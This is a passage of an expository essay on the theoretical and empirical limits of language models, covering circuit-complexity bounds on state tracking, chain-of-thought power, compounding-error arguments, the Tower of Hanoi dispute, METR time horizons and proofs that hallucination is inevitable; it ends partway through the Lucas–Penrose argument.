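The trick fails with four objects because nested lists of this sort stop moving anything after a few levels. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Liu and colleagues that constant-depth shortcuts exist in such cases. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether transformers can use all of these shortcuts. It also describes a recurrent design, a variant of the gated DeltaNet, that can track any system with a finite number of states, including five shuffled objects. The limit therefore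 applies to transformers and their close relatives, but not to every network that could be trained on text.

Random lists are no easier than specially chosen ones. He and colleagues prove this by disguising a list. Suppose the moves are $g_1,\dots,g_n$. Choose random rearrangements $h_0,\dots,h_n$ and replace each $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1}g_ih_i$. The disguised list looks completely random, but multiplying its moves together cancels each of $h_1,\dots,h_{n-1}$ with its inverse. This leaves $h_0^{-1}(g_1\cdots g_n)h_n$, and removing the two outer terms gives the original product. A circuit can make many disguised copies at once, give them to a solver that is only somewhat reliable on random lists, and tally the results. The whole construction is exact on every list, and it has constant depth if the solver does.

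The theorem rules out a single network that works for all lengths, but a transformer that spent two layers on each round of the tree would need only sixty layers to handle about a billion swaps, far more than anyone would type. When a model loses track after a few dozen swaps, the more likely explanation is that it never learned the tree method in training. Trained networks tend to learn shortcuts that work at the lengths they were trained on and fail at longer ones. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* makes a similar point about its own task, noting that the bound does not establish why models make errors on finite tests.

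### Whether TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is still a conjecture

AI systems settled so many open problems in 2026 that a bound resting on a conjecture needs checking in case the conjecture has been settled. TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ was still unproved in November, when both papers on state tracking stated results conditional on it. In January, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) had described it as widely believed but a fundamental open problem.

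Related questions also remain open. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, observed that OpenAI's 372 results did not include a proof that NEXP lies outside P/poly. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and P/poly is the class that polynomial-size circuits can solve. As of August 2026, researchers had not even ruled out that polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth can solve every problem in NEXP.

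A circuit lower bound from late November cannot separate TC⁰ from NC¹, because it concerns a problem that constant-depth circuits can solve. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that an OpenAI paper on multiplying matrices also contained the first lower bound of its kind for general circuits, which researchers had been looking for since the early 1970s. The bound shows that deciding whether a list contains a duplicate takes at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some positive $a$, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $n$. A constant-depth circuit can still find duplicates by comparing all pairs at once.

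A proof might be closer than it sounds. Parity requires at least about $n^{1+1/2.41^d}$ wires in a threshold circuit of depth $d$. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that proving the same kind of bound for a problem like the shell game, with numbers arbitrarily close to 1 in place of 2.41, would separate the classes. As of August 2026, nobody had published an improvement on 2.41.

Nearly everyone in the field expects the separation to hold. If it failed, some constant-depth circuit could solve the shell game in a single pass, but a transformer still might not be able to, since TC⁰ is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute.

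### Composing two functions

Another kind of proof counts how much information one attention layer can move, so it doesn't rely on the conjecture. Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou introduced it in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of $n$ people, then the home town of each of $n$ people, and asks where Ann's mother lives. The first list is a function $f$, the second is a function $g$, and the question asks for $g(f(x))$, where $x$ is Ann.

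In a single layer, the final position computes its query before it receives any information from the lists. It can look up Ann's mother, but it cannot use her name to search the second list, because both lookups happen at the same time. Whatever it collects from the second list must therefore contain enough information to give the right answer whoever Ann's mother is.

An attention head returns a weighted average. The part that comes from the second list consists of a weighted sum of value vectors, which is $d$ numbers, and the total of the weights, which is one more. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits for each number, the second list contributes at most $H(d+1)p$ bits. Now keep Ann and the second list fixed, and imagine changing only who her mother is. If the layer always answers correctly, the same bits must yield the right town for each of the $n$ candidates, so they encode the entire second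 list. A list that assigns one of $n$ towns to each of $n$ people has $n^n$ possible versions, which takes $n\log_2 n$ bits to specify. A layer that never errs must therefore satisfy

$$H(d+1)p\;\ge\;n\log_2 n.$$

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 heads in each layer and value vectors of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the left side is 198,144. The inequality fails only when $n$ exceeds roughly 14,000, but GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the bound could not affect even one of its 96 layers on any prompt it could accept. Peng and colleagues stated the main caveats: the theorem covers a single layer, the functions must be larger than the layer's capacity, and the layer need not be wrong every time. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) applies the argument to one-layer state-space models, an alternative to transformers.

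A second layer removes the difficulty, since the first can fetch the mother's name and the second can look up the town. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu study what happens when the number of functions grows with the number of layers. They treat each layer as a round of communication in which every position receives messages of $2Hdp$ bits from earlier positions, then performs unlimited computation of its own. They prove that for any fixed $L$, a transformer with $L$ layers can compose $L$ functions, listed in an unhelpful order, only if its heads, width and precision together grow as some power of the input length. Adding one more layer exponentially reduces the size needed. The proof needs no unproven assumption and, unlike Hahn's theorem on parity, covers ordinary attention. But the power is tiny for a network with dozens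 of layers, so this bound too implies little about prompts of ordinary length.

### How written steps change the class

All these bounds apply to one pass. A model that may write before it answers gains power according to how much it writes.

Very short notes add nothing at this scale. If the model writes $3\log_2 n$ symbols, each a 0 or a 1, only $n^3$ different notes are possible. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a constant-depth circuit can try all of them in parallel. For each note, the circuit checks that every symbol is the one the model would have written after the symbols before it, and that the note leads to the answer yes. An OR gate combines the results. This circuit is only two stages deeper than the original, so it is still in TC⁰. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a model that plays the shell game must write more symbols than this.

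A number of steps proportional to the input length is enough. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with linearly many steps can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check while reading once from left to right. The shell game is such a task, with 120 states. A model that writes out the arrangement after each swap would produce these lines:

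| Swap | Slots 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

Each new line depends only on the line above and the next swap. With 120 possible lines and ten possible swaps, the rule is a table of 1,200 entries, however many swaps there are. The network needs no tree, because it produces each line with a new set of passes. But a thousand swaps require a thousand lines. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* proposes avoiding this by having the language model interpret each event while a separate, exact component tracks the state.

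With polynomially many intermediate steps, a transformer can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. In the proof, the model writes down what an ordinary computer does at each step: its internal state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along its memory. Attention adds up the past moves to find the current location, then looks up the last symbol written there. The model cannot go beyond polynomial time, because each pass takes polynomial time and there are only polynomially many passes.

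Researchers have also begun to prove how many steps particular tasks require. Peng and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer must write at least about $\sqrt N$ tokens to compose functions repeatedly, given a prompt of length $N$. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer needs a number of steps proportional to the input length to compute parity. The 2026 hierarchy theorem shows that even slightly more steps let a transformer solve strictly more problems, which implies that no fixed sub-polynomial number of steps is enough to solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. A developer can choose to let a model take the number of steps a task requires.

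### What training finds

A network may be able to represent a method that training never finds. Chiang and Cholak saw this with a very simple task, deciding whether a string starts with 1, which a network can solve by attending to the first position. But as strings get longer, the other positions take a growing share of the attention, so networks trained on short strings could fail on long ones. A small change to how attention scales with length fixed the problem.

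*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies idealised transformers meant to capture rules that carry over from short inputs to longer ones. In these transformers, the first half of an input of length $2N$ can pass only about $\log N$ bits to the second half. Checking whether the two halves are identical requires about $N$ bits, so no such rule can do it. The task is nevertheless in TC⁰, because a circuit can compare all the matching positions at once. The TC⁰ upper bound therefore overstates what a model trained on short examples will do with long ones.

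A model trained by rewarding correct answers can't learn from lists of 500 swaps if it never gets one right. It will sometimes be right on lists of three or four swaps, and those rewards can teach it the line-by-line procedure that longer lists need. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* proves that, in a simple setting, rewarding final answers alone can produce step-by-step reasoning, but only with the right training data.

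### Counting operations instead of depth

The popular version of these limits counts operations and leaves out circuits. *LLMs and computation complexity*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a language model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard that token is to predict. It concluded that the model must fail at anything that requires more, such as applying the scrambling function SHA-1 to a string 500 times, because otherwise all problems could be solved in constant time.

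That last step confuses a single question with a family of questions. Applying SHA-1 500 times to a short string is one finite computation, and a large enough network could contain the whole circuit. A commenter made this objection, and the post's author accepted it. The argument then supports only the weaker claim that any given network fails beyond some problem size. The author added, more convincingly, that training would be unlikely to find SHA-1, because a nearly correct version produces completely wrong output, which leaves no gradual path to follow.

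The post's own tests with GPT-4 don't support the argument from operations either. GPT-4 squared a 3 × 3 matrix correctly when it showed its working and got every entry wrong when it did not. Squaring such a matrix takes 27 multiplications, and a model of that size performs billions of operations for each token, so it cannot have run out of them. In another test, GPT-4 found four numbers in a list of fifty that added up to a target. The author thought it had written and run a program until commenters pointed out that it could not run code. There are about 230,000 ways to choose four numbers from fifty, and none of the sums exceeded 400, so a typical target had hundreds of solutions and GPT-4 may have found one by chance.

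Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka made the argument more formal in "Hallucination Stations" (2025). For a prompt of $N$ tokens, attention takes about $N^2d$ operations, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The time hierarchy theorem shows that for any such time limit, some problems take longer to solve. The Sikkas conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, will inevitably hallucinate on tasks that exceed its limit, and that it cannot reliably check other systems' work on those tasks.

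A single pass is limited by how many stages it can run in sequence, so counting total operations can make a task look too hard or too easy. Both the post and the Sikkas use matrix multiplication as an example, because the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ steps. But two $n\times n$ matrices have $2n^2$ entries, so a prompt that lists them has at least $2n^2$ tokens, and comparing all pairs of tokens takes about $4n^4$ steps, which is more than $n^3$. The TC⁰ theorem does not exclude the task either, because each entry of the product is a sum of $n$ products, which threshold circuits can compute in constant depth. The shell game takes only $n$ table lookups, far fewer operations than a single pass performs, but is probably impossible in one pass for long lists.

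Writing out steps gives a model more stages and more operations. The Sikkas reply that each step of a reasoning model has the same limit as before, and that such models write too few tokens for hard tasks. The first point is true but doesn't limit the total computation across steps. The second concerns the token budget, which developers have been raising quickly. According to Aaronson, the OpenAI model that solved 372 open problems used an average of about three hours of heavy computing on each one. The LessWrong post had called working step by step "a neat trick" that did not seem an important improvement.

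Hallucination also doesn't follow from a lack of time, because a model that cannot finish a calculation can say so, or write a program and have a computer run it. Vishal Sikka himself told Wired in January 2026 that components built around a language model can overcome the limitation. For some of the hardest examples, such as confirming that a delivery route through many cities is the shortest possible, there is no known fast method, and a person working by hand would do no better.

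## The argument that small errors pile up

A language model that writes out its steps is not subject to the limits on a single pass, but each extra token is another chance to make a mistake. Yann LeCun argued from this that no amount of training can make such a model reliable over long answers. PPC Land reports that he called these models "doomed" in slides for a seminar at New York University.

Suppose each token has probability $\varepsilon$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

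$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If a model goes wrong once in a thousand tokens ($\varepsilon=0.001$), its chance of getting the whole answer right is about 37% for $n=1{,}000$ tokens and less than 1% for $n=5{,}000$. Scrapbox's *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces posts in which LeCun wrote that training can reduce the error rate but "cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He thought a solution would require models that do not generate text by repeatedly adding a token to what they have already written.

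The same formula gives the highest error rate that a long task allows. To get through 1,048,575 steps with 90% probability, a model needs $(1-\varepsilon)^{1{,}048{,}575}=0.9$, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most about one in ten million. No ordinary test of a language model could detect an error rate that low.

But the formula also suggests that small improvements are more valuable than they look. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that the chance of success falls to a chosen level $s$ after $\ln s/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ steps. For a 50% chance of success, an error rate of 1% per step allows 69 steps and an error rate of 0.1% allows 693. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer, though the gain seems minor on a test of single steps.

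### What the formula assumes

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself said that independence is a strong assumption.

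Independence turns out to matter less than the constant rate. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that token $t$ leaves the set of correct answers, given that all the earlier tokens stayed inside it. The chance of a correct answer is then exactly

$$(1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2)\cdots(1-\varepsilon_n),$$

whether or not the errors are independent. This product goes to zero if every $\varepsilon_t$ stays above some fixed positive number, but it need not do so if they shrink. If the first token has a 1 in 4 chance of going wrong, the second 1 in 9, the third 1 in 16 and so on, the product never falls below one half, however long the answer. Real models need not follow that schedule. The example shows only that a positive chance of error at every token does not by itself doom long answers.

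Error rates also differ between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes most errors to a small number of key tokens where the text could go in several directions. Suppose a thousand-token answer has twenty such tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the model is almost certain to get the rest right. The answer is then correct 82% of the time, whereas with a 1% error rate at every token it would be correct 0.004% of the time. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. It includes measurements of how attention concentrates on a small part of the context, which do not establish where the mistakes happen. And if longer answers contain proportionally more key tokens, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly.

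Whether a mistake makes an output fail depends partly on what counts as success. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines success as producing an output within a set tolerance of a reference answer. One wrong line can invalidate a proof, but a long report can still be useful with a clumsy sentence in it. A model may also correct a wrong line before giving its answer.

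Miranda suggests a simple way to model recovery. At each step, a model that is on track goes off it with probability $e$, and one that is off track returns with probability $r$. After many steps it is on track with probability

$$\frac{r}{r+e}.$$

If $e$ is 0.1% and $r$ is 10%, this is 99%, and it stays there no matter how much longer the model writes. Miranda proposes fitting both this curve and LeCun's to the same data, collected from models that work with a proof checker and can go back when it rejects a step.

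Repetition can help even when a single attempt never corrects itself. Suppose a model gets a step wrong 1% of the time, and a program takes the majority of three independent tries. The majority is wrong only if at least two tries are wrong, which has a probability of at most

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003.$$

Running each step three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate per step from 1% to about 0.03%. Over a thousand steps, this raises the chance of a flawless run from 0.004% to 74%, for three times the computation. The method works only if a program can compare the answers and the mistakes are independent across tries. If a step misleads the model every time, the majority answer will still be wrong.

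### Multiplication and running sums

The best-known formal version of the argument is in *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues. They asked models to multiply whole numbers, a task that breaks down into many small multiplications, additions and carries. GPT-4 got 59% of products right when both numbers had three digits and 4% when both had four. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones.

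Their theorem concerns a model that applies the same operation again and again. Suppose it makes a new error with probability at least $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a wrong intermediate result leads back to a right one with probability at most $c$. In the long run, the probability of a wrong result is then at least

$$1-\frac{c}{c+\varepsilon}.$$

If recovery is impossible, $c$ is zero and failure becomes certain. If $c$ is 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, the theorem guarantees an error rate of only about 1%, which agrees with Miranda's calculation. So the theorem implies near-certain failure only where recovery is much rarer than error. This condition is realistic for long multiplication without checking, because later steps hardly ever correct a wrong carry. It is less realistic for a model that checks the product by a second method.

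*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found a failure that the compounding of independent errors does not fully explain. The last digit of a product is the easiest to work out, because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Yet two models failed to predict it when they wrote the whole product from left to right. They were more accurate and more confident when the earlier digits were correct, so a wrong early digit made a later digit harder to get right even though the two were unrelated.

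Sinha and colleagues studied the same effect in a task that required no planning and almost no arithmetic. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But among the models that answered without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result. The rate on the first turn was far lower, so it must have risen in later turns.

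To find out why, they rewrote the transcripts so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues suspect that errors lead to more errors because models are trained to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

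LeCun's formula was therefore too optimistic for these models, but models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time at 2,100 steps, its average error rate was about one in 3,000 steps.

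Exponential decline is still common. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs in which nine models worked as agents on tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve with a constant failure rate fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. In the rest, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly. The comparison did not include a curve that allows for recovery, so it cannot rule one out. It does support the warning that a good score at one length is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a task twenty steps longer.

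### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a more dramatic failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers past each other and rearranging stacks of blocks.

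Models without step-by-step reasoning did better than those with it on the easiest versions of the puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Both kinds failed completely on the hardest versions, whatever the computing budget. Giving the models the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not prevent this failure. Many readers took the results as proof that reasoning models do not really reason.

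The number of disks, however, is a misleading measure of length. Solving the puzzle with $N$ disks takes at least $2^N-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer and squares the chance of success. A constant error rate of 1% per move would produce this:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
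| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

This looks like a collapse on a chart with the number of disks along the bottom, although the model reasons the same way with ten disks as with five. Sinha and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to execution, because the models had the right procedure and followed it for many moves before making a mistake.

Length does not explain everything, though. The Apple researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The number of moves also grows at a different rate in each puzzle. According to *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), the checkers puzzle takes $(N+1)^2-1$ moves and the blocks puzzle takes a number roughly proportional to $N$. With $N=10$, that is 120 moves for the checkers and as few as ten for the blocks,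 compared with 1,023 for Tower of Hanoi.

Alex Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with two objections to the tests. First, the largest Tower of Hanoi solutions were longer than the models' output limits allowed. In informal trials, models that could not list every move for 15 disks could write a short program to do so. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and the Apple researchers had counted such cases as failures by the models.

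The objection about River Crossing is correct, but the one about output limits explains only part of the results. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models had. But the solution for eight disks needs fewer than 3,000. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the models as mostly successful up to five or six disks, after which the success rate plummets to zero, so the models began failing long before the solutions exceeded the token limit.

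A Spanish team re-ran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and reached a similar conclusion. The team let the models solve Tower of Hanoi in smaller portions, which removed the problem of output length, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When the team used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. The Apple tests had therefore found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, but one of the four puzzles had greatly exaggerated it.

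### A million steps without an error

Five months after the Apple paper, Meyerson and colleagues used a small language model to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, completed the 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. It used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before answering and was far from the strongest model available.

MAKER keeps the model's answers short. For each move, a program starts a fresh call to the model and supplies the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The program repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next call. It discards any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers are often signs of confusion.

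A simple argument shows why the voting is so effective. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by $k$ has a mirror image, with right and wrong exchanged, in which the wrong answer wins by $k$. The first sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones and the second has $k$ fewer, so the first is more likely by a factor of

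$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, if an answer needs a lead of one vote to win, the odds that the vote picks the right answer are 999 to 1, and a million-step run is almost certain to fail. A lead of two gives the whole run just over a one-in-three chance of success, and a lead of three gives it a 99.9% chance. A billion steps would need a lead of only four. The total computation therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

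All this assumes that mistakes on the same step are independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps were harder than the average suggested, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If they had kept the long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes would both have been wrong on many more steps. The error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew. This fits the design, in which each call is given only one position, so earlier mistakes and a lengthening text cannot affect it.

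MAKER achieves the reliability that LeCun's formula seemed to put out of reach, with a model that still generates one token at a time. The model's error rate on a single attempt never came close to one in ten million, but the system's did, because a program compared the attempts. A system can therefore complete a long task reliably even though, as LeCun correctly argued, training cannot bring $\varepsilon$ to zero.

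The million-step success is narrower than it sounds, because the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and a few lines of ordinary code can solve the puzzle. Most long projects are not already divided into small steps with one right answer each, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find such a division itself. Voting also fails when the model's most common answer is wrong.

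### Task length measured in human time

For work that does not divide so neatly, the most influential data come from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. It has models attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and pays skilled people to do the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which that curve crosses 50%. This measures how difficult a task the model can handle, rather than how long the model works, since it usually finishes much faster than a person.

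The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple version of LeCun's formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$2^{-t/T}.$$

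The horizon acts as a half-life. A model with a one-hour horizon completes a two-hour task 25% of the time and a three-hour task 12.5% of the time. The task must be about a third as long as the horizon for 80% reliability, and about a seventieth as long for 99%. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part means failing the task, and that the models of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

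People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours, where a constant failure rate would predict 6%. Models did not fit it perfectly either. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, when a constant rate implies about three times.

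Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he endorsed an analysis by Gus Hamilton that replaced the constant rate with a curve of the form

$$e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

If $k=1$, the failure rate is constant, and if $k$ is smaller, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A model would then do better on very long tasks than the half-life implies, and worse on very short ones. Ord added that this curve and METR's curve fit the data almost equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty. Much practical work needs at least 99% reliability, and the data don't show how long a task models can complete at that level.

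Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot show whether the failure rate really falls during a task. For example, suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half four hours, and each task's failure rate is constant. Overall, 55% of one-hour tasks fail, yet the success rate on two-hour tasks is only 21% lower than on one-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall only because nearly all the harder tasks have already failed within the first hour.

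Running the same task twice can help show whether a model's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the rate falls, two successes are as likely as one success at a task more than twice as long, and if it rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long. For five leading models in METR's first data release, Zhao finds that the equivalent task is less than twice as long, which is evidence against a falling rate. For METR's later set of tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times used to measure task length. The first result could also arise because human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for a model.

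METR's description of GPT-5 supports that explanation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each run were a coin toss, all six would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from tasks the model could not do, even with repeated attempts or a vote among them, rather than from small errors that happened to pile up. The compounding argument applies best to the third of tasks with mixed results.

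### How far the horizon has moved

Reliability over long tasks is a real constraint, and researchers can measure it, but its level has changed quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates of the 50% horizon for successive models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
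| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in under three years. Under Ord's original model, the failure rate per minute of human work fell by the same factor. LeCun's formula is compatible with a fall of any size, since it contains no estimate of how small $\varepsilon$ can become.

The newest figures are much less precise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift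 the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI models, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

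Horizons on everyday work also seem to be shorter than METR's tasks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from the same month, compares projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI, and finds that the models handled much shorter tasks in practice than projected. At 80% reliability, the horizon inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas a company's work often depends on unwritten context. A model that lacks this context can fail no matter how rarely it makes small errors.

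## Theorems that say a language model must sometimes be wrong

Better training and repeated attempts have greatly lowered the error rates of language models, but some researchers have tried to prove that the rate can never reach zero. Their theorems concern hallucination, meaning fluent, confident output that is false. Theorems from computability theory cover every possible computer program, while theorems from statistics cover models that imitate the text they learned from. Popular accounts often fail to distinguish the two. It is worth asking whether either kind, like the halting problem theorem, also applies to every other computer and, if human thought is computable, to people.

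### Diagonalisation

Georg Cantor used diagonalisation in the nineteenth century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. Given any list, the method builds something that differs from every item on it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, apply it to language models. They list the models in one direction and all possible questions in the other. With yes-or-no answers, the corner of the table might look like this:

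| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 4 | no | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes | yes |

The bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal. If that row gives the correct answers, model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 is wrong about question 2, and so on down the list. More training does not help, because the list has a separate row for each model at each stage of its training. Xu and colleagues also make each model wrong about infinitely many questions. They let answers be any text and choose a correct answer to question $i$ that differs from the answers the first $i$ models give to it. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every question after it.

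The proof covers every computer program that always gives an answer, and it uses no facts about transformers or training on text. If a computer could in principle predict a person's answers, those answers could be a row in the table too.

The theorem also doesn't identify a question that all models get wrong. A program can work out the bottom row by running model $i$ on question $i$ and giving a different answer, so some program outside the list gets every question right. The theorem does rule out a training procedure that would arrive at the truth whatever the truth is. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers cannot eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. But the truth in the proof is defined to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that the facts of history or chemistry are like that.

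They claim less in their discussion than in their title. They accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, and that the main theorem does not apply to a model with access to a database, a search engine or other information beyond its training examples. One of the tasks they list as too hard for current models is writing out every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet. For $n=100$ there are about $10^{30}$ strings, so no person or computer could finish the list either.

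### Whether people are exempt

The comparison with people would fail if human thought were not computable. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that it is not, and Penrose developed the argument in two later books. Their argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any formal system $F$ (a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check) that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. For such a system, Gödel constructed a sentence $G$ of arithmetic that amounts to "$F$ does not prove this sentence". If $F$ proved $G$, it could also prove that $G$ has a proof in $F$, which contradicts $G$. So if $F$ is consistent, it does not prove $G$, and $G$ is therefore true.

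Suppose that $F$ captures everything a mathematician could ever prove. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that $G$ is true, but $F$ cannot prove $G$. So $F$ does not capture the mathematician's abilities, and Lucas and Penrose conclude that no computer program could capture them.

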